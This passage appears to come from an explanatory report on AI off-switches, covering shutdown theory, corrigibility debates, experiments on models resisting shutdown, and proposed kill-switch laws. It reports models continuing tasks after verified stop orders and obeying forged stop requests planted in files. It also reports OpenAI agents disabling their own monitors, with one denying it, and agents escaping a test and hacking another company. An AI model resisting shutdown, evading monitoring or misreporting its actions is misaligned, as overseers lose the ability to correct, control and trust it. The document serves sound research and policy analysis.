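The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks,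 Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had by then disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

No public evidence links these inquiries to a film. The Commission's reported questions are about containment and testing, which is where things went wrong in July, and its officials could have taken them from OpenAI's reports.

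They may still face a legal obstacle. The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing because of an exemption for research. If those lawyers are right, the Act would apply to a model only once a company put it on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype behind most of the July attack.

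## Shutdown experiments and the idea of the off-switch

In the film *2001*, HAL pleads and its speech slows as the surviving astronaut disconnects it, and the danger is over within minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI took ten days after its first useful alert to reach the last running version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack.

The scene rests on the assumptions that HAL is one machine in one place, that a human knows when to act, and that shutting HAL down will not stop anything else people need. The astronauts do give some thought to what depends on HAL. They plan to disconnect its higher functions and keep the automatic systems that run the ship.

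The idea of an off-switch for thinking machines is at least 17 years older than the film *2001*. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

### From one room to many data centres

A company that hosts its own model has something like an off-switch, and Anthropic used one in June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which did not require anyone to enter a server room. It had restored access by 1 July. The control was crude because Anthropic could only cut off all users at once, and it would not have affected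 a copy on somebody else's computers.

Another place to intervene is the separate program that turns a model's outputs into actions, such as sending an email or running a command. Perez points out that this program is ordinary software. Someone can stop it by revoking its passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. However, these controls belong to different organisations. The developer can stop the model, the customer can stop the program, and the cloud company can cut off the machines, but often none of them can stop the whole system.

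Knowing when to act is hard even with a simple switch. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Everyone there could see the hazard. An AI agent that drifts from its task one reasonable-looking step at a time gives much less warning, and OpenAI's staff had alerts in June that they did not recognise as serious. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Automatic classification makes that figure approximate, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that most of the systems were not stopped.

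Stopping a system can also do damage. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release the hot or pressurised material inside. The machine in *WarGames* that nobody could safely unplug is an extreme version of this problem. AI agents pose a milder version, because an agent that stops halfway through a task leaves behind scheduled jobs and instructions it has already sent.

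| Assumption in *2001* | A model served from many data centres | What shutdown needs |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | Many copies and versions, and programs that act on their outputs | A current list of all of them, and a way to revoke their permissions |
| One place | Several sites and several companies, each with partial control | Controls at each site that the model cannot alter |
| A human who knows when to act | Staff who receive many alerts, most of them harmless | Good monitoring, a threshold agreed in advance, and a person with the authority to act |
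| Nothing else depends on it | Customers, other software and unfinished tasks | A safe order for closing things down, a fallback, and conditions for restarting |

A real switch also has to be secure, a problem that doesn't arise for HAL. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. A switch that could turn off a whole country's AI would be an even more attractive target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that anyone building one would have to answer, including who should control it, when to press it, and how to stop hackers or a misbehaving AI from using it to shut off other systems.

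### The off-switch game

These requirements would be hard to meet even if the machine didn't interfere. But as Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Staying in operation is therefore an instrumental goal for almost any machine with a task.

Russell was one of the four researchers behind *The Off-Switch Game*, which asks whether a machine could have a reason to leave its switch alone. The game has a human and a robot, although the robot could be any AI system. The robot wants to do what is best for the human. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know exactly, and it has three options:

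- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the switch.

A human who judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], an average in which every bad outcome counts as 0 instead of as a loss. This is never less than E[U] or 0, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

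Suppose a robot's planned action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. Deferring has the highest expected value, so the robot's goal alone gives it a reason to leave the off-switch working.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which falls to zero when e is about 0.43, so in this example the human is still worth asking even if they are wrong two times in five.

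This example is reassuring because a robot that stopped relying on its supervisor here would switch itself off. A more confident robot would do something worse. The next table uses the same values, +10 and −20, but changes the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring stops being best | What the robot does beyond that |
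|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure of itself will bypass any human who errs more than about one time in fifty. This is sometimes the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is just as confident but mistaken would bypass the human too. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful.

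Later work made the result more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if humans are imperfect, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, as the last two rows of the table illustrate.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U there, and then decide. Whether the robot defers therefore depends on what other information it can get, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises, and an agent with internet access can get a great deal.

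### Objections to the game, and replies

The most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human and has roughly the right idea of what that could be. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already raised doubts about relying on this. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, despite the usual incentives to resist. They imagine a machine whose goal is to make people feel as satisfied as possible. It is uncertain how to do this, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. They would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about which drug to use, not about its goal.

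Researchers also tried to build obedience into the machine's goal by rewarding it for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the size of the reward is a problem. If the machine expects 10 points from carrying on and 5 from shutting down on command, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. At exactly 10, it is indifferent.

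Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed aiming for this indifference. He began with a guard whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The guard is little protection if the AI has a reason to get control of the detonator, so Armstrong wanted to remove that reason. But an indifferent machine also has no reason to preserve its off-switch, and might dismantle it because the parts were slightly useful for something else.

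Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would shut down when its shutdown button was pressed, neither prevent nor cause the button to be pressed, build other agents only if they also obeyed the button, and otherwise do its job. None of their designs met all of these conditions. The condition about other agents matters in practice because an agent could obey and still leave its subagents running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore distinguishes the decision to obey from the actual shutdown of the system and its subagents.

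Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, applied the objection to the kind of uncertain machine that the off-switch game is used to recommend. In Carey's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a programming slip has reversed a sign, so that the machine counts a serious harm as a benefit. The human loses 50 points if the harm occurs, and the machine's action would cause it half the time. In the 5 per cent of cases where both conditions hold, the machine ignores the order to stop, because carrying on scores better under every possibility to which it gives any weight. The average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, which is more than the machine could gain in all the other cases, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

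Carey then has the programmers add a fixed rule that makes the machine stop on command, whatever it calculates. The human can now expect to gain 0.9 points instead of losing points. The gain disappears if the machine can find a way around the point where the command applies.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that the problem doesn't depend on a mistake. He proved that an agent will reliably try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed and meets some ordinary-looking conditions for rational choice. One of these conditions is that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

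In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this condition is more questionable than it looks. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when he asks. A request changes the situation because it is evidence that continuing could end badly, and because an agent with any regard for people's wishes will see a difference between interfering with the button and doing so after being asked not to. Thorstad accepts that AI systems won't always do what we want, but he thinks this is very different from a system going ahead after being emphatically warned of a catastrophe.

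This is a good reply if the machine has some regard for people's wishes. But the main purpose of a shutdown control, as Carey argues, is to work when every other assurance has failed, and the machine's regard for our wishes is one of those assurances. Thorstad has shown that the theorem doesn't establish that catastrophe is likely, but this doesn't give engineers a reason to leave out the shutdown control.

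Other researchers have replied with new designs. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) would give the shutdown command absolute priority over every other goal, since no finite penalty for disobeying could outweigh every possible reward. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) would make shutdown the machine's final goal, and they argue that the risk of it manipulating people into pressing the button is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. Thornley would train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but Thorstad objects that such an agent would pass up a longer run even when it could do far more good with the extra time. Thornley's approach has worked in small simulated worlds where agents collect coins, which are far simpler than the setting of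 a commercial model with access to a company's computers.

### Palisade's tests

Until 2025 most of this was theory. Then Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether commercial models would let themselves be shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a series of maths problems to solve on a computer it could control. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model answered later problems anyway.

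The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time, Thorstad reports. That was without any instruction about shutdown. An instruction to allow it made a very large difference to two of the three:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow yourself to be shut down | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
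| Allowing it takes priority over literally every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Developers give a model standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which is supposed to take priority over what the user types. Palisade also found that, contrary to what a developer would expect, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Perez concludes that even a firm instruction is one more consideration for the model to weigh, and that a dependable way to stop the model has to come from outside it.

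The tests gave the models access to the mechanism that was about to shut them down, which customers of a commercial service don't normally do. A developer that ends a run from its own servers doesn't have to warn the model or rely on its cooperation. Palisade's results are therefore evidence about what models will try if they have that access, but little evidence about how often they have it.

### Conflicting orders

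Researchers at Google DeepMind doubted that the models were trying to survive. They built a similar test and ran it mainly on their own company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than going straight to shutdown as a failure, a stricter measure than Palisade's.

Without any instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. With a warning to allow it, the figure was 84 per cent. In the other 16 per cent, its written reasoning was about finishing the maths or at least saving the answers. When the researchers made it clear that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which is when a wish to survive ought to have been strongest. The same instructions worked in all 500 runs on each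 of two OpenAI models. Gemini's written reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

On this reading, the models were told to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but not clearly told which instruction took priority. HAL faces much the same conflict in Clarke's novel.

The two groups disagreed less than the headlines suggested. A Palisade researcher agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not from a general wish to survive. But Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which did not end the resistance in every model. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than their own wording. A few words can evidently decide whether a model allows its own shutdown, which is a worrying weakness in a safety control.

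People still disagree about how worrying a task-driven refusal should be. The DeepMind researchers regard it as a risk of accidents, because a developer who can set a model's goals in plain language can also tell it to put shutdown first. The opposing view is that the theory never required a survival instinct. On this view, a model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems is doing what the coffee example predicts, and it could do the same for almost any other task. An instruction about shutdown fixes that one behaviour but doesn't change the reasoning that led to it.

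The DeepMind results are strong evidence that those models have no robust wish to survive, and anyone who cites Palisade's 2025 figures as proof of a real-life HAL is wrong. But the DeepMind results are only weak evidence that such behaviour will stay easy to correct, because nobody can write an instruction for every situation in advance. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models, on a low-stakes task.

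### Real and false orders to stop

Later tests removed some of the ambiguity. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted a request to stop into records of agents at work and asked a model to continue from that point. They tested seven models with six versions of the request, such as a plain order to stop, a production emergency and a budget warning. They placed each version at ten points in 150 tasks or recorded sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from a trusted operator.

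With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second set, and 1.4 per cent on conversations with real developers. These rates are low, but no model stopped in every test, and some carried on after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. This happened in about three-fifths of the failures in the developer conversations, or a little under 1 per cent of those tests. In one case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

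Conflicting orders can't fully explain a case like that, since the model had an explicit, verified instruction to stop. As in Palisade's tests, the model's stated reason was still about the task, not survival. Some models took the budget warning as a reason to work faster. But stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why a model did something, and the models gave no reason in about half the failures on the first set of tasks.

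The researchers had first run the test without the signature check, on fewer cases. They also hid false stop requests in files and data that the agents read during their work, where the right response was to ignore them. The results for the second set of programming tasks show how the two problems are connected:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a false request |
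|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Almost any text could stop Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes its apparent obedience less impressive. Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of tests when it had no way of checking the order and in none when it had one, so its refusals may have been sensible caution about an unsigned message. The numbers for false requests are small, so the exact ranking is not reliable, but a gap between 0 and 26 out of 32 would be hard to explain by chance.

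Fiction rarely includes a false order to stop, because the audience knows who is at the controls, but real agents have received such orders. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a company trained its agents to obey every stop request, anyone who could message them could shut them down. Requiring a signature check is more useful, and it improved results for nearly all the models.

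In the tests on the two sets of programming tasks, most models that failed to stop issued the next command without announcing a refusal. An operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed them.

Some developers also use one AI system to watch another, which works only if the watcher will report or stop the other. Fortune (2026) covered a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human writing or might have something like a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation is established, but a developer would want to test for the behaviour before giving one model control of another's off-switch.

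### Two agents and their monitors

Experiments like these place models in artificial situations, which the models often identify as possible tests. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases from its everyday work. Both concerned monitoring, which people use to tell when a shutdown is needed, rather than shutdown itself.

On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then denied it when the programmer it was working for asked. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial.

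OpenAI did not have a satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed routine instructions too zealously, or they may have had a tendency to avoid being watched. Excessive zeal fits the first case well, since the agent had orders not to send messages and an alert could count as one. It fits the second case less well because of the denial, although models also make false statements about their work by mistake. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring turned off, which makes a one-time glitch less likely.

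The astronaut in *2001* knows to act because HAL has killed the rest of the crew. OpenAI's programmer had to rely on a monitor, but the agent had removed it, and its answer was that the monitor was still there. A shutdown control would not have helped someone who believed that answer. The monitor has to run where the agent can't change it, and people need a way to check that it is on without asking the agent.

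## Kill-switch laws and bills

Lawmakers began writing off-switches into legislation before anyone had tested whether commercial models would allow their own shutdown. In 2024, the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a clause on a "stop" button. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year, which would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act that September.

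The name "kill switch" fits all of these laws and bills only loosely. They differ on who must be able to stop what, who decides to stop it, and what has to happen first.

| Text | Who must be able to stop it | What they must be able to stop | Who decides | After what event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | One high-risk system, such as hiring software | That person | None specified |
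| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, and large cloud companies | Training, the model, and modified versions the developer controls | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance |
| H.R. 9917 | Large companies that offer the model to others | A model that took over $100 million of computing to develop | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | For a government order, an incident on a list |
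| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies selling advanced AI models in the United States | The model | The company | An emergency |

### The button and the full shutdown

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, lending, policing and running power grids. The company that makes such a system must design it so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. A bank employee who distrusts what the loan software is doing, for example, can stop it without waiting for something to go wrong or for an official to order it.

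The clause resembles factory safety rules more than *2001*. EU law has long required emergency stops on most machinery, so the drafters had an obvious model outside film. (The European Parliament had recommended "kill switches" for robots in 2017, in a resolution better known for its ideas about legal personhood.) The reference to a safe state also addresses the problem found in chemical plants, where an abrupt halt is itself dangerous. But the button stops only one system doing one job. It cannot stop a general-purpose model in every data centre that runs it. For that, the EU relies on the Commission's separate power to restrict a model's sale. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

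SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Large cloud companies would also have needed to be able to shut off the computers a customer was renting, so that they could stop a model running there if its developer lost control of it.

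The bill also addressed when to shut a model down, which staff find hard to decide in practice. Each developer would have had to write down in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown, though the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules. In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He did not single out the shutdown duty, but the advanced AI law he signed in 2025 leaves it out, though it does require companies to report serious incidents.

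### Which companies H.R. 9917 covers

H.R. 9917 sets two financial thresholds and requires both, although FindLaw presents them as alternatives. The computing used to develop the model must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the model to others, directly or inside another product, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' earnings. A start-up with an extremely capable model and few customers would therefore be exempt.

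Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt a model in its first year on sale, because that model earned nothing the year before. The drafters probably meant the combined revenue from all of a company's large models, but a company might argue for the literal reading.

The $100 million threshold is close to the older thresholds that count operations. If an AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, $100 million buys 50 million hours of about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations each, or roughly 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total. That is a little under the 10<sup>26</sup> in SB 1047 and in Biden's order. But if the rental price halved, training the same model would cost half as much, so a model just above the $100 million threshold would drop below it without becoming any less capable.

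The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this when updating the bill's definitions of the companies and models it covers. The Secretary would have to make these updates, through the department's cybersecurity agency, within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

### What counts as an incident

The government could give an order only after a "covered incident", which means that at least one of these things has happened outside testing:

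- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

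The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, alters its own safety restrictions or gets unauthorised access to its own weights.

This is a far better threat model than most films offer. It doesn't require the machine to be conscious or angry, and it covers unauthorised access to the weights, which is the step just before self-exfiltration. One weak point is that concealing an intention would be hard to prove, but concealing an action is enough.

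Only unintended conduct has to cause serious damage to count. The government could therefore act on a warning sign without waiting for a disaster, but a fairly trivial event, such as an agent switching off a monitor that got in its way, could also qualify.

### Slowing, restricting and stopping

Every company the bill covers would have to be able to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how serious and how immediate the danger is:

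| Measure | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Throttling | The model answers fewer requests an hour or runs on fewer chips |
| Restricting an ability | It still answers questions but can no longer run code |
| Suspension | The company takes it offline while staff investigate |
| Moving to a backup | A hospital's software goes back to an earlier version of the model |
| Shutdown | The company stops running the model |

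Suspending a single account could be the most useful of these powers, because it stops a customer who is misusing a model without affecting anyone else. Films about rogue machines have no equivalent, since HAL and Skynet don't serve many separate customers.

After an incident, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order the company to take any proportionate action. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, warn its users where it could, and confirm that it had done so. Officials would check this through an audit or inspection, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress.

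The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its *telemetry*, the automatic records of what it did. Investigators would need the weights to run the model again under controlled conditions and find out why it misbehaved. In *Terminator 2*, by contrast, the heroes destroy the surviving parts of the first Terminator so that nobody can build Skynet from them. The preserved weights could still be stolen, and the bill has no specific rule on how to guard them.

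A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from AI, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine is around 15 per cent of daily income. Such a company could lose less money by defying a shutdown order than by obeying it. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the more serious threat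 to the largest companies.

H.R. 9917 resembles the fictional off-switch mainly in its title. In *2001*, one astronaut decides to shut down HAL and does it himself, while the bill divides the job among a company that keeps the controls working, a department that can order their use, auditors, and a court that can overrule the department.

### The bill and the July incident

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they say the bill addresses problems in two recent incidents, including the escape.

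But the escape did not prompt the bill. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and a week before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The incident served as an illustration for a bill that had already been drafted, much as *WarGames* did for an existing computer crime bill.

This may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two gaps. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the July attack began during a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, but most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had not released.

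Lawyers could dispute the first gap. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" and that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks. Some exclusion for testing makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, as Palisade did, and companies would do less of this research if every success counted as an incident. The drafters could keep that protection and close the gap by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test.

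The second gap is harder to dismiss, although the Secretary could narrow it by changing the definition of a covered company. The Secretary's yearly updates do not cover the definition of an incident, so only Congress could change the testing exclusion.

Without these gaps, the agents' conduct would have qualified on several grounds. They pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended, got round security checks and falsified some of their records. Yet the bill would probably have changed little about how the attack ended. OpenAI could already stop its models, but for eleven days it did not know that it needed to. The bill requires a company to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but does not require the company to look for incidents.

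### Kennedy, Paul and the Terminator

Kennedy's bill is simpler. It would require developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down in an emergency, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Hill, Kennedy told the Senate that anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would need a kill switch, and that companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. His worst case was an AI that improves itself repeatedly until humans can no longer control it.

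Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected because he wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing a broad requirement that might affect search engines and medicine. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. The next day Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

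H.R. 9917 shows how a bill can answer part of Paul's question. A doctor, or a small company that makes prescribing software, would fall far below the bill's revenue threshold and would not have to build a kill switch. But if the software ran on one of the large models, an order to shut down that model would stop the software too. Doctors would need a plan for losing the model, even though someone else would control the switch.

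On the published accounts, the press brought in the Terminator, and it is not certain that either senator mentioned it. The word does not occur in the remarks that The Express Tribune reproduced. A Fox News headline described a Senate grappling with "'Terminator' fears", and the title of Lower (2026), *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, also puts the word in quotation marks. The quotation marks could mean that a senator had used the word, or only that an editor was keeping a distance from it. Checking the Congressional Record, the official transcript, should settle the question.

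Commentators also linked the House bill to science fiction. FindLaw mentioned Skynet in its account of the bill, and Charles (2026) put it in his headline, *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday* (2026) went further, describing the bill as inspired by science fiction and offering a scenario in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers. But the sponsors' press release, which includes statements from five supporters, does not mention a film or a novel. Supporters compare the bill to the brakes on a car. A bill with "kill switch" in its title does resemble the stories, and the sponsors may have chosen the name because voters would recognise it, but nobody has produced evidence that a story shaped the text.

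### Bill Gates's objection

Eleven days after the Senate exchange, NBC broadcast an interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called the kill switch "kind of a weird thing". He thought models had not reached the point where they seize computers and nobody can shut them down. He said the discussion "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are", Giella reports.

Gates called AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near" (Osmonbekov, *'A billion deaths'*, 2026). In the short term, he was more worried about people using AI for cyber attacks or bioterrorism than about AI acting alone, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026), and he wanted Congress to require safeguards such as monitoring.

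The sponsors had argued the opposite in July. Lieu, citing his computer science degree, said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, including making financial transactions and controlling transport, and that powerful systems can "resist human intervention". In their press release, the sponsors noted that no law required developers to keep a working way to intervene. They also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement, though people in a poll don't have to weigh the downsides of a shutdown.

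Gates is right about the state of the technology in one important respect. Although the July agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, OpenAI could still shut them down. He is less convincing when he treats this as a reason not to discuss the switch. If models might one day resist, controls should be built and tested while those controls still work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that a clever model may copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch. H.R. 9917 requires companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, but it doesn't require that the control be beyond the model's reach or that anyone practise using it. Government rules could add both requirements, and the bill also calls for voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

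His point about monitoring is stronger. The failures of July were mostly failures of monitoring, which is not the main focus of either kill-switch bill. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, addresses it more directly. The bill would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them as they run and revoking their access. This is a less memorable idea than a kill switch, but it might have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents were in its systems.

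H.R. 9917 partly answers Gates on misuse by humans. A terrorist's use of a model is presumably "unintended" by its developer, so the government could act once the deaths or damage reached the threshold. Before then, only the duty to be able to suspend risky accounts would help.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government had in effect shut down two commercial models before either bill existed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over concerns about their hacking ability, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

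Export law lets the department require a licence before sensitive technology leaves the country. It also treats releasing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, because the person could take the knowledge home. A ban on access by foreign nationals therefore applied to those in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone for 19 days.

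The order brought about a fast and complete shutdown, but the shutdown was complete only because of that gap in Anthropic's records. A company that checked its users' passports could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to break into a bank. Lieu's office calls the use of an export law awkward, which seems fair.

H.R. 9917 would limit the government more than the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does. The bill would require a listed incident and a report to Congress, and it would let the company go to court. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual kind of court review.

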